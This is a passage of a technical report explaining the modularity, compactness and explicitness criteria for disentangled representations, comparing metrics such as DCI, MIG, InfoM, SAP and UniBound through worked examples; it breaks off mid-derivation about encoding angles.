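# Modularity, compactness and explicitness as separate criteria for disentangled representations

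## Factors, codes and the three criteria

A disentangled representation is an encoding of data that separates the underlying properties that vary across the data. For pictures of faces, such an encoding might store face size, hairstyle and eye colour in separate numbers, so that changing the hairstyle does not change the number for eye colour. Machine-learning researchers usually train neural networks to produce these encodings, hoping that people will find them easier to interpret and that later programs will need fewer examples to learn a task from them. Researchers have never agreed on one definition of the term, and until 2018 most of them judged success by eye. They varied one number at a time, generated the corresponding images and looked at what changed.

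Two 2018 papers, Eastwood and Williams's *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* and Ridgeway and Mozer's *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, each replaced the single aim of disentanglement with three criteria. A representation is modular if each of its dimensions carries information about at most one underlying property. It is compact if each property is encoded in one dimension, or very few. It is explicit if a simple function, usually linear, recovers each property from the encoding.

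### A world of size and colour

Suppose a program draws images of a single disc on a plain background. Only the disc's size and its colour, which runs along a scale from blue to red, change between images, and the program picks each independently at random. Size and colour are the *factors*, the variables that generate the data, and their number, M, is 2.

An image consists of thousands of pixel values, many of which depend on both factors at once. An encoder, typically a trained neural network, turns each image into a much shorter vector of numbers, called the *code*. Each dimension of the code is a *latent*. With two latents (d = 2), ideally one tracks size and the other tracks colour. Their order and scale don't matter. With ten latents, Eastwood and Williams would expect an ideal code to use two and leave eight "dead", with no information about either factor. Some papers use "code" for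 a single dimension. This report uses it for the whole vector, following *Measuring Disentanglement*, a widely used review of the field's metrics by Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022).

*Mutual information* measures how much a latent reveals about a factor, as the reduction in uncertainty about the factor once the latent's value is known. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values, where p is the probability of each value. If large and small discs are equally common, a person who has not seen the image has one bit of uncertainty about size, as with a fair coin. The mutual information between a latent and size is then one bit if the latent determines size, and zero if the two are independent. A latent that partly predicts size can provide less information than intuition suggests. If latent 1, whatever its value, makes one size three times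 as likely as the other, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is only about 0.19 bits.

This measure assumes that the factors have been chosen with some care. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit images, where type and colour are different concepts but colour depends statistically on type. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) notes that a latent that copies one factor exactly will still have positive mutual information with any factor correlated with it, and so will fail a test of modularity even though the encoder is not at fault. This would happen in the disc world if most of the large discs were red.

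The other way to find out what a code contains is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a factor from the code. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the latents. A nonlinear probe can combine them in other ways. A random forest, for example, averages many decision trees, each of which sorts codes by a series of thresholds. A code can contain information that a linear probe cannot recover. Suppose the disc is large when the two latents have the same sign and small when their signs differ. The latents then determine size completely, but no weighted sum of them separates large from small. Ridgeway and Mozer draw two codes that each carry one bit about a two-valued factor, and a straight line separates the two values in only one of them.

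### The importance table

Most of the scores in this field start from a table with one row per latent and one column per factor, in which each entry states how much that latent tells about that factor. Here is one for the disc world, with invented numbers:

| | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Latent 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Eastwood and Williams fill in such a table using probes. Their linear probe is a lasso regression, which penalises large weights and so pushes unneeded ones to zero. Each entry is the absolute value of the weight on the corresponding latent. With a random forest, the entry reflects how often the trees split on that latent. Ridgeway and Mozer train no probe for this step. They sort the values of each latent into 20 bins of equal width and compute the mutual information between latent and factor. In the table above, the entries in each column are shares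 that add up to 1, following *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), which extends Eastwood and Williams's 2018 framework.

Modularity is measured along the rows. Latent 1 mostly encodes size but has 0.2 under colour, and latent 2 is somewhat more modular, with 0.8 for colour and 0.1 for size. Compactness is measured down the columns. Latent 1 supplies nine tenths of what the probe uses to predict size, while colour is more spread out, with a fifth of its share in latent 1. The 0.2 entry therefore lowers both the modularity of latent 1 and the compactness of colour, which makes the two criteria look like one in so small a table. With more latents than factors, the two can diverge. If a third latent held part of the information about size and nothing else, it would be perfectly modular, but the size column would be less concentrated than before.

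Neither the rows nor the columns measure explicitness. Because the entries are shares, the size column could look the same for a probe that predicts size perfectly and for one that barely beats a guess. An entry of 0.9 could also belong either to a latent that rises steadily with size or to one that alternately rises and falls as the disc grows. To find out how simple a probe can be and still recover a factor, one has to train probes of limited power and look at their errors.

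### Two routes to the same list

Eastwood and Williams wanted a fair way to compare existing models. They rendered 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in five factors (two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue), trained four kinds of model with ten latents each, and scored the codes on all three criteria. Ridgeway and Mozer came from research on deep embeddings, in which a network learns to place images of the same class close together. They believed their new training method would also separate factors, and they needed a way to test this. They ran the test on drawings of video-game characters and photographs of toys.

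In a footnote, Ridgeway and Mozer state that they developed their criteria "in parallel with and independently of" the other pair, and they find it encouraging that several groups were converging. The agreement carries some weight, although both pairs were trying to make sense of much the same earlier work. By Ridgeway and Mozer's account, one existing measure of disentanglement covered modularity and compactness while another covered only modularity, so two models could rank in opposite orders under the two measures even if neither measure was faulty.

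The two lists correspond as follows.

| Ridgeway and Mozer | Eastwood and Williams | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Disentanglement (D) | Each latent carries at most one factor |
| Compactness | Completeness (C) | Each factor sits in one latent, or very few |
| Explicitness | Informativeness (I), roughly | A simple function recovers each factor |

The term "disentanglement" can mislead because, as the first row shows, it names both the whole aim and, in the DCI framework, one part of it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise computes a modularity score and leaves explicitness aside, because it takes modularity to be the property that corresponds to disentanglement. The terms have still not fully settled. *L-VAE* (2025) follows good practice in choosing six metrics to cover all three criteria, but it describes modularity as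 whether a change in a factor affects only a single dimension. Read literally, that is a condition on a column, which is closer to compactness.

The third row needs more caution than the other two because the original definitions differ, although *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) treats the two names as equivalent. Eastwood and Williams define informativeness as the error of the chosen probe, and they warn that it depends on the probe's power. In their 2018 results, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, the code of a variational autoencoder (VAE, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) had an error of 0.37 with a linear probe and 0.09 with a random forest. The error for InfoGAN, an image generator trained to make its inputs recoverable from its pictures, was 0.23 with the linear probe and 0.13 with the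 forest. InfoGAN's code thus had the lowest error of the four codes tested with the linear probe, but a higher error than the VAE's with the forest. The VAE's code contained more information about the factors, but in a less accessible form, so Eastwood and Williams preferred the forest for measuring informativeness.

Ridgeway and Mozer instead used a fixed type of probe. Their explicitness score measures how well logistic regression, a linear classifier, distinguishes the values of a factor. Eastwood and colleagues later described this as simply informativeness with a linear probe, and in 2022 they gave the two ideas separate scores. Informativeness depends on the lowest error that a probe of any power achieves, and explicitness on how quickly the error falls as the probe grows more powerful. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* had already proposed a similar division of explicitness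 into informativeness and simplicity. Carbonneau and colleagues, however, use "explicitness" to mean that a factor can be recovered completely from the code, and regard a linear relation as only the simplest and arguably the most desirable case. The 2022 division is more useful because a single word for both ideas would hide the difference between the VAE and InfoGAN.

### A forerunner in signal separation

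The row-and-column idea is older than any of these papers. In independent component analysis (ICA), the task is to recover several unknown signals from recordings that mix them, as when a few microphones pick up a few speakers at once. A mixing matrix A turns the sources into the recordings, and an algorithm looks for an unmixing matrix W that undoes it. The order and scale of the sources are unrecoverable, so the best possible result is that the product P = WA has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column. Yang and Amari (1997), in *Adaptive On-Line Learning Algorithms for Blind Separation*, measured the distance from that ideal with the error

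$$E = \sum_i \left( \sum_j \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{ik}|} - 1 \right) + \sum_j \left( \sum_i \frac{|p_{ij}|}{\max_k |p_{kj}|} - 1 \right)$$

The first term divides each row's entries by the largest entry in that row, then adds up the results for all the entries except the largest. The second does the same for each column. If the four numbers of the disc table were the entries of P, the rows would contribute about 0.35 and the columns about 0.36, for a total of 0.71, where a perfect separation scores 0. Amari, Cichocki and Yang had earlier used the same expression as a "performance index" in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, and *Linear Independent Component Analysis via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses a rescaled version to compare two separation methods.

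Eastwood and Williams acknowledge that the ICA error is related to their own scores, with its row term corresponding to disentanglement and its column term to completeness. Adding the two terms does little harm in ICA, where there are as many outputs as sources. If a square, invertible P has a single non-zero entry in every row, it must also have a single non-zero entry in every column, so a code that is perfect on one score is perfect on both. A learned code often has more latents than factors, and it can then be perfect on one score but not the other. Eastwood and Williams therefore report the scores separately. The ICA error also has no counterpart to explicitness, because everything in that setting is already linear.

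### What remains in dispute

Higgins and colleagues found that all previous approaches accepted modularity, and *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) also reports general agreement on it. There is less agreement on compactness and explicitness.

By 2018, researchers disagreed about whether compactness belongs in the definition. Higgins and colleagues cited seven recent methods and four metrics that assume it, and ten other methods and Ridgeway and Mozer's metric that allow a factor to occupy several latents. Van Steenkiste and colleagues note that modularity and compactness together suggest a one-to-one match between factors and latents. Such a code is easy for a person to interpret. Ridgeway and Mozer agree that it is, but they exclude compactness from the defining features. Their main example is the orientation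 of an object, which a pair of latents can represent without the artificial jump that a single number makes between 359 and 0 degrees. Eastwood and Williams, whose ideal code gives each factor one variable, also accept that models with standard assumptions about their latents cannot be expected to represent a circular factor with a single variable.

The second disagreement is over whether a linear readout must be able to recover the factors, which everyone agrees the code should contain. Higgins and colleagues observed that most models were not designed to represent the factors linearly, yet a few metrics penalized models for this. Their own definition is based on transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. It requires linearity only of a special class that they call *linear* disentangled representations. Ridgeway and Mozer chose a linear standard because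 the next stage of processing is often a neural network whose units compute weighted sums. They accept that a different next stage would justify a different standard. Some codes that fail their linear test would pass one based on a Gaussian classifier.

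## Modularity and latents that carry several factors

Modularity, the least disputed of the three criteria, requires each latent to depend on at most one factor. If that factor stays fixed, changing the others does not change the latent's value. In the disc world, a latent that tracks size is modular if changing the disc's color never changes the latent's value. A dead latent also counts as modular because no factor affects it.

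### Blocks of latents

This definition does not limit how many latents can encode a factor. Ridgeway and Mozer describe a modular code as one whose latents fall into separate groups, one per factor, where the values in a group do not respond to any other factor. If latents 2, 3 and 4 encode only colour, the code is still modular.

A group of latents is needed when one factor takes several numbers to describe. If the disc can move around the picture, its position can be treated as a single factor with coordinates x and y. A code might store this position in two latents, x + y and x − y. Both depend only on position, so the group is modular. But if x and y count as two factors, each latent depends on both, and the code is not modular. Modularity therefore depends on the list of factors as well as on the encoder.

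Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, give the block version a formal definition. There are K factors, each possibly with several dimensions, and L blocks of latents. A rule σ assigns every factor to a block and leaves no block empty. The code must then have the form

$$h(s) = \Big( h^{(j)}\big( (s_i)_{i:\,\sigma(i)=j} \big) \Big)_{j=1}^{L}$$

where s_i is the value of factor i and h^(j) computes block j from the factors assigned to it and no others. If K = L, each block holds exactly one factor. If there are fewer blocks than factors, some block must hold several, and Matthes and colleagues speak of partial disentanglement.

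*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), a paper on causal representation learning, proves that the estimated block depends only on the true block, which is modularity, and that the true block depends only on the estimated one, so the encoder has lost nothing about those factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequences such as video and audio, also uses groups of latents, and its modularity score measures whether each group affects a single factor.

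The list of factors matters even more when one factor determines another. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. As with correlated factors, even a latent that copied the voltage exactly would fail a test of modularity.

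### Why nearly everyone accepts it

The argument for modularity is that when one factor changes, the latents for the other factors stay the same. Eastwood and Williams imagine a code with separate latents for an object's class, position, pose and texture. When the object moves, only the position latents change, so a program that reads only the class latents does not need training examples of every class in every position. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, apply the same reasoning to new combinations. A network that has learned blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares should recognise a yellow circle if it identifies "yellow" and "circle" separately.

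Modularity doesn't depend on whether colour has one latent or five, so an author can reject compactness and keep modularity. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) rank modularity first, explicitness second and compactness last.

Demanding modularity makes no sense when the images depend only on a linear combination of the factors and the factors' joint distribution is spherically symmetric, as it is for independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. The data would then look the same after any rotation of the factors, so no learner could tell size and colour from two rotated mixtures of them. Eastwood and Williams accept that their disentanglement and completeness scores are not valid in this case, although their informativeness score still is.

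### Four scores for a row

The scores in common use are all computed one row of the importance table at a time, and they differ in how heavily they penalize a second entry in the row. In the disc table, the rows are (0.9, 0.2) for latent 1 and (0.1, 0.8) for latent 2, where the first entry is for size. The three scores here other than DCI use mutual information, so for them the entries are in bits. Each factor has two equally likely values and therefore one bit of entropy.

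Ridgeway and Mozer compare each row with an ideal row that keeps the largest entry and sets the others to zero. For latent 1 the ideal row is (0.9, 0). They add up the squared differences, divide by the square of the largest entry times M − 1, and subtract the result from 1. With m_ji for the information that latent j carries about factor i, and an asterisk for the factor with the largest entry, this gives

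$$\text{modularity}_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \neq *} m_{ji}^2}{(M-1)\, m_{j*}^2}$$

Latent 1 has a deviation of 0.04 / 0.81, or about 0.05, so it scores 0.95. Latent 2 scores 0.98. The score of the whole code is the unweighted average, 0.97. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on pretraining for embodied agents, reports this average alongside the DCI scores.

The DCI score first turns the row into shares that add up to 1. Latent 1 has shares p of 0.82 and 0.18. Eastwood and Williams then compute the entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base M so that equal shares give exactly 1, and subtract it from 1:

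$$D_j = 1 + \sum_i p_{ji} \log_M p_{ji}, \qquad D = \sum_j \rho_j D_j$$

The entropies are 0.68 and 0.50, so the latents score 0.32 and 0.50. The weight ρ_j is the latent's share of the total importance in the table, which is 1.1 out of 2 for latent 1 and 0.9 out of 2 for latent 2. The weighted average is 0.40.

Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, designed MIG-sup as a supplement to the mutual information gap, a compactness score. The original gap shrinks when one factor is split between latents, but several factors can share a latent without affecting it. MIG-sup takes the gap along the row instead. It divides each entry by the entropy of its factor, subtracts the second-largest result from the largest, and averages over the latents:

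$$\text{MIG-sup} = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j} \left( n_{j*} - n_{j\circ} \right), \qquad n_{ji} = \frac{I(z_j; v_i)}{H(v_i)}$$

Here the circle marks the runner-up, and J is the number of latents that count as meaningful. Both rows of the disc table have a gap of 0.7.

InfoM, the modularity part of a set of three scores that Hsu and colleagues call InfoMEC, divides the largest normalised entry by the sum of its row. It then averages over the latents and rescales the result so that a row of equal entries scores 0:

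$$\text{InfoM} = \left( \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j} \frac{\max_i n_{ji}}{\sum_i n_{ji}} - \frac{1}{M} \right) \Big/ \left( 1 - \frac{1}{M} \right)$$

The two fractions are 0.82 and 0.89, and the score is 0.71. Hsu and colleagues prefer a fraction to a gap because a gap depends only on the two largest entries. With five factors, the rows (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have the same gap of 0.4, but their InfoM scores are 0.69 and 0.29.

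| Score | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Whole code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MIG-sup | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| InfoM | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Ridgeway–Mozer modularity | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The same table thus yields scores from 0.40 to 0.97, depending on the metric. Part of the difference arises because Ridgeway and Mozer's formula divides the smaller entry by the row maximum and then squares the result. For latent 1, division turns 0.2 into 0.22, and squaring reduces that to 0.05. Without the squaring, the code would score 0.83. The rest of the difference arises because DCI uses entropy, which rises steeply as soon as a second share appears. A share of only 0.18 produces 68% of the maximum entropy. For a latent with half as much information about colour as about size, Ridgeway and Mozer's formula gives 0.75, while InfoM gives 0.33 and DCI 0.08.

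The metrics differ more when there are more factors, because Ridgeway and Mozer also divide by M − 1, where M is the number of factors. A latent that carries equal information about two of ten factors and none about the other eight scores 0.89 on their formula, 0.70 on DCI, 0.44 on InfoM and 0 on MIG-sup. A score of 0.97 on the Ridgeway and Mozer formula is therefore weak evidence of modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues found that the formula gave overly high scores in most of their experiments, and they attribute this to the division by the row maximum.

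The scores also differ on trained models. In 2023 Hsu and colleagues averaged results over four image datasets. A plain autoencoder had an InfoM of 0.40 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.12, while their own model, which restricts each latent to ten learned values, had 0.76 and 0.59. The two scores ranked models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In 2026 Joshi and colleagues tested scores on constructed codes and reported that DCI disentanglement falls close to zero for almost any linear mixing of the factors. A low DCI score therefore need not mean that the latents are thoroughly mixed, and scores from different formulas are not comparable.

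Dead latents, which carry no information about the factors, need separate treatment. Suppose the disc code has a third latent of this kind, and a finite sample yields estimates of 0.002 bits about size and 0.001 about colour. DCI gives this latent a weight of about 0.0015, so the overall score stays at 0.40. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula depends only on the ratio of the two estimates, so the latent scores 0.75 and lowers the average to 0.90. If both estimates were exactly zero, the formula would divide zero by zero.

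MIG-sup leaves out latents that are not "meaningful", but Carbonneau and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues did not specify how to decide which latents are meaningful, and that the choice can change the score a great deal. Here the score is 0.70 without the third latent and 0.47 with it. InfoM removes latents that barely vary. It removes a continuous latent if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest latent's range, so it would keep a latent that varies widely but at random.

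MIG-sup is also not a pure test of modularity, because it depends on how much information a latent carries as well as on how exclusively that information concerns one factor. A latent with 0.4 bits about size and none about colour is perfectly modular, but MIG-sup gives it 0.4, while the other three scores give it 1.

### Packing two factors into one latent

A latent can carry several factors without losing any. Let a and b be independent random digits from 0 to 9, and let an encoder with a single latent store z = 10a + b, so that the pair (4, 7) becomes 47. A decoder that can divide z by 10 recovers both factors exactly, with a as the whole-number quotient and b as the remainder. The latent carries all 3.32 bits of each digit, so it is as far from modular as a latent can be.

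For a linear probe, however, z is effectively a slightly noisy copy of a. Each digit has a variance of 8.25, and multiplying a by 10 multiplies its variance by 100, so the variance of z is 101 × 8.25. The best linear prediction from z therefore explains 100/101 of the variance of a (about 99%) and 1/101 of the variance of b (about 1%).

The scores differ in the same way. Ridgeway and Mozer's formula, MIG-sup and InfoM all give 0 when computed from the exact mutual information. DCI with a random forest also gives 0, because both forests have only one latent to split on. But DCI with a lasso probe and no penalty gives 0.56, because the weights for a and b are in a ratio of 10 to 1.

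Ridgeway and Mozer's own procedure does worse because each of its 20 equal-width bins covers five values of z. Knowing the bin is enough to identify a, but only to tell whether b is below 5. The row becomes (3.32, 1), and the score rises from 0 to 0.91. Hsu and colleagues object to binning because the results vary greatly with the choice of bins. For continuous latents, they instead estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points.

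If every latent carries at most one factor, d latents can carry at most d factors. When the number of factors M is greater than d, the encoder must either pack several factors into one latent or lose some of them. Digits can be packed without loss because they take discrete values. A continuous encoder cannot do the same with continuous factors, because no continuous function maps every point of a square to a different point on a line. If it packs size and colour into a single latent, it must give some different discs the same value. Packing is also fragile, since an error of three units in z makes b wrong, though it usually leaves a intact.

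A latent can carry several factors and still lose information about each. Mahon and colleagues describe a two-valued latent that is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and random for yellow squares and blue circles. Someone who sees only the latent can guess colour correctly 75% of the time, and shape equally often, so the latent carries about 0.19 bits about each. If the encoder had copied only colour, the latent would have carried one full bit about colour and nothing about shape. Limited capacity may also explain some of the units in language models that respond to several unrelated concepts.

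Even when a code has plenty of latents, one latent can carry several factors, and its row of mutual information values may not show this. Suppose a and b are independent coin flips, and a code has three latents: a copy of a, a copy of b, and a latent that is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they agree. The third latent has no mutual information with either a or b individually, so its row is (0, 0) and it looks dead. Yet changing either flip alone changes this latent, so it is not modular by the exact definition. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* (2021) points out more generally that scores computed one latent at a time do not account for how latents interact.

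Mahon and colleagues propose a test, neuron knockout, that detects this case. They match each factor to a latent, remove that latent, and train a nonlinear classifier to predict the factor from the rest. In the coin example, the second and third latents together determine a, so removing the copy of a does not lower the accuracy, and the code fails the test. The test is stricter than modularity requires, since a code with two exact copies of a would also fail. This fits the stricter notion of disentanglement that Mahon and colleagues mostly adopt, in which each factor has a latent to itself.

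### Modular codes that leave factors out

An encoder can also achieve modularity by discarding information. For example, a code for the disc world might have a single latent that copies size and ignores colour. The latent's row is (1, 0), and the code scores a perfect 1 on Ridgeway and Mozer's formula, MIG-sup and InfoM. It also scores 1 on DCI with a lasso probe, because the probe gives the latent a weight near zero for colour.

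DCI with a random forest can make the opposite error. The colour forest has only one latent to split on, so that latent receives all the importance even though the forest cannot predict colour. The latent's importance row becomes (1, 1), and a perfectly modular code scores 0.

Ridgeway and Mozer recognised that their average does not show whether each factor is well represented, which they call the *coverage* of the code. They use the explicitness score to check it. But a linear readout measures coverage poorly. In the packed-digits example, it explains 1% of the variance of b, and it would explain 0% if the encoder had discarded b. A probe that can extract the last digit distinguishes the two cases. It is therefore better to pair a modularity score with informativeness, measured with a powerful probe.

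The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each factor to one latent and averages the correlations, is no substitute because it can miss dropped factors. Joshi and colleagues constructed codes that copied some factors and dropped the others. MCC covered only the matched pairs, so it stayed at 1.0 even when the code kept a single factor. When the factors were independent, R², the fraction of their variance that a probe explains, fell in proportion to the number dropped, to about 0.7 when the code kept seven of ten.

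R² can penalise a code that has lost no information. In the circuit, temperature and current determine both resistance and voltage, so a code with latents for only those two factors is complete. When a dropped factor depended on one retained factor, as resistance does on temperature, Joshi and colleagues' probe learned the relation and R² stayed near 1. When it depended on two retained factors jointly, as voltage does, their nonlinear probe failed to learn the relation and R² fell.

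## Compactness and factors spread over several latents

Compactness limits how many latents store the same factor, which modularity does not. A code is compact if, for each factor, one latent or very few store all the code's information about that factor. In the disc world, a code that stores size only in latent 1 is compact with respect to size, whatever else latent 1 stores. The packed digits are perfectly compact because they share a single latent, though this also makes them as far from modular as possible.

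The definitions differ in strictness. Eastwood and Williams consider how fully a single latent captures each factor. Ridgeway and Mozer write "only one or a few", which seems to allow an angle to be stored in two latents, yet they treat that code as not compact. The common scores follow the stricter definition and are meant to reach 1 only when each factor is stored in a single latent.

### Scoring the columns

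All four common scores are computed column by column from the importance table. In the disc table, the size column is (0.9, 0.1), and the colour column is (0.2, 0.8).

DCI completeness applies to each column the entropy formula that DCI disentanglement applies to each row. The logarithms now have base d, the number of latents, so a factor spread evenly over every latent scores 0. With q_ji for latent j's share of the column for factor i,

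$$C_i = 1 + \sum_j q_{ji} \log_d q_{ji}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i C_i$$

The two entropies are 0.47 and 0.72, so size scores 0.53, colour scores 0.28, and the code scores their average, 0.40. This average is unweighted, unlike the one for disentanglement, so a factor the probe cannot predict counts as much as one it predicts perfectly.

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, subtracts the second-largest entry in the column from the largest and divides by the entropy of the factor:

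$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \frac{I(z_*; v_i) - I(z_\circ; v_i)}{H(v_i)}$$

If each factor has one bit of entropy, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.6, and the MIG is 0.70.

SAP, the attribute predictability score, uses the same kind of gap but fills in the table differently. As Carbonneau and colleagues describe it, a separate small model predicts the factor from each latent alone. For a continuous factor the entry S is the R² of a linear regression, and for a categorical factor it is the accuracy of a decision tree, adjusted for unequal class sizes. Then

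$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \left( S_{i*} - S_{i\circ} \right)$$

InfoC, the compactness part of InfoMEC, is the InfoM formula applied to the columns:

$$\text{InfoC} = \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \frac{\max_j n_{ji}}{\sum_j n_{ji}} - \frac{1}{d} \right) \Big/ \left( 1 - \frac{1}{d} \right)$$

The next table gives the results for the disc code. The SAP calculation treats the four entries as R² values. The last column gives the results for the same code with eight dead latents added.

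| Score | Size | Colour | Whole code | With eight dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI completeness | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| MIG | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| InfoC | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

DCI completeness doubles because the base of the logarithm rises from 2 to 10, which shrinks the entropies. Comparing completeness between codes of different lengths is therefore unsafe. Eastwood and Williams avoided the problem by giving all their models ten latents. InfoC is unaffected because Hsu and colleagues remove inactive latents first. Without that step, InfoC would rise to 0.83.

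MIG, SAP and InfoC agree here only because there are two latents and each column adds up to 1. With three active latents, compare the columns (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). MIG is higher for the second column, at 0.4 against 0.2. DCI is higher for the first, at 0.39 against 0.14, because the first column's information is spread over fewer latents. InfoC is 0.4 for both.

Like MIG-sup, the two gap scores fall when information is missing, even if a single latent holds everything the code contains about the factor. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the SAP gap can be small because two latents both predict the factor well or because none does. SAP also penalises nonlinear relations. If a factor a is uniform between −1 and 1 and one latent stores a³, that latent determines a exactly, but a linear fit has an R² of only 0.84.

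These differences affect which trained model looks best. In their 2023 experiments, Hsu and colleagues gave every model twice as many latents as factors. On InfoC, averaged over four datasets, the β-TCVAE (a variational autoencoder with a penalty on dependence between latents) scored 0.59 and their own quantized model scored 0.50. On DCI completeness, the β-TCVAE scored 0.27 and the quantized model 0.47. Hsu and colleagues had expected the β-TCVAE to lead because they regard its penalty as effectively optimising compactness. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two compactness scores was 0.59, lower than the correlation between the corresponding modularity scores.

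### Copies, parts and joint storage

Quite different codes can have low compactness scores. A code might hold two copies of a factor a, with z1 = a and z2 = a. Either latent is then enough to recover a, even if the other is lost.

A code might instead store different parts of the factor in different latents. If a takes the values 0 to 3, z1 can store the first binary digit of a and z2 the second. Each latent narrows the four possible values to two, so recovering a requires both latents.

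Two latents can also determine a factor together when neither carries any information about it alone. Let the factor a be a fair coin flip, let r be another fair flip unrelated to the image, and let z1 = a XOR r and z2 = r. The XOR of two flips is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Someone who sees only z1 = 1 knows that a and r differ, but a is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The latent z2 is just noise, but z1 and z2 together determine a exactly. A one-time pad in cryptography hides a message in the same way, with r as the key.

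MIG is 0 for all three codes because, in each code, the two latents have equal normalised mutual information with the factor. The values are (1, 1) for the copies, (0.5, 0.5) for the parts and (0, 0) for joint storage.

*Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, is a way to separate these cases. It divides the information that two variables carry about a third into four non-negative amounts. Redundant information R is available from either variable. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from one and not from the other. Synergistic information S is available only from the two together. For a factor v, they must satisfy

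$$I(v; z_1, z_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$$I(v; z_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(v; z_2) = R + U_2$$

Tokui and Sato's *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* applies this to codes of any length by letting z1 be one latent and z2 be all the others. (They also call S "complementary" information, a term easily misread as meaning a factor stored in parts.) In their terms, a code is ideal for a factor when all the information about that factor is unique to one latent.

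There are three equations and four unknowns, so the equations alone do not always settle the amounts. They do give a range for each. In bits, the ranges for the example codes are:

| Code | z1 alone | z2 alone | Both | R | U₁ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The equations show that the copies are purely redundant and the joint code is purely synergistic. For the parts, they establish only that R = S and U₁ = 1 − R bits. Intuitively, the two binary digits share no information, so R should be 0. But Williams and Beer's own measure gives R = 1, because it depends on how much each latent reveals about each value of a, not on whether the latents reveal the same thing. Researchers have since proposed many other measures, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information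 decomposition* (2026) reviews their properties. Tokui and Sato avoid choosing among them by using only the ranges, which hold for any measure that satisfies the equations.

Their score, UniBound, is built from the lowest possible value of the unique information:

$$\text{UniBound} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_i \frac{1}{H(v_i)} \max_j \big[ I(v_i; z_j) - I(v_i; z_{\setminus j}) \big]_+$$

Here z with the subscript \j stands for all the latents except j, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as 0. UniBound equals MIG when there are two latents, but they can disagree completely when there are three. If z1 = a, z2 = a XOR r and z3 = r, the column is (1, 0, 0), so MIG is a perfect 1, although z2 and z3 together hold a second copy of a. UniBound subtracts the information in that copy and gives 0.

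Tokui and Sato worked out a continuous version. They started with five Gaussian factors, each stored in its own latent with a little noise, and appended five more latents that held a rotated mixture of the original ones. As the mixture grew stronger relative to its own noise, UniBound fell from 1.63 to 0, while MIG never fell below 1.47. (Both can exceed 1 because the factors are continuous.)

Learned codes show similar patterns. In 2021 Tokui and Sato trained several kinds of variational autoencoder with six latents on images of simple shapes. On the dSprites dataset, FactorVAE, another model with a penalty on dependence between latents, had a higher MIG than the β-VAE but a low UniBound. The ranges showed large redundancy, with little of the factor in any other single latent but much of it in the remaining latents together. The β-TCVAE separated position and size on the same dataset but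 stored orientation synergistically. Tokui and Sato suggest that orientation is hard to separate there because the orientation that counts as 0° is arbitrary for each shape. FactorVAE's redundancy and the β-TCVAE's synergy would probably need different remedies. The ranges are more useful than UniBound for telling them apart, because UniBound gives copies, parts and joint storage the same score of 0.

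### Why an angle does not fit on a line

Ridgeway and Mozer object to requiring compactness mainly because a single latent encoding an angle θ jumps when θ completes a full turn. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) doesn't jump, because it moves around a circle as θ increases and returns to its starting point.

No cleverer choice of latent avoids the problem. Let f(θ) be any continuous function that assigns one number to each orientation, and compare each value with the one half a turn away:

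$$g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$$

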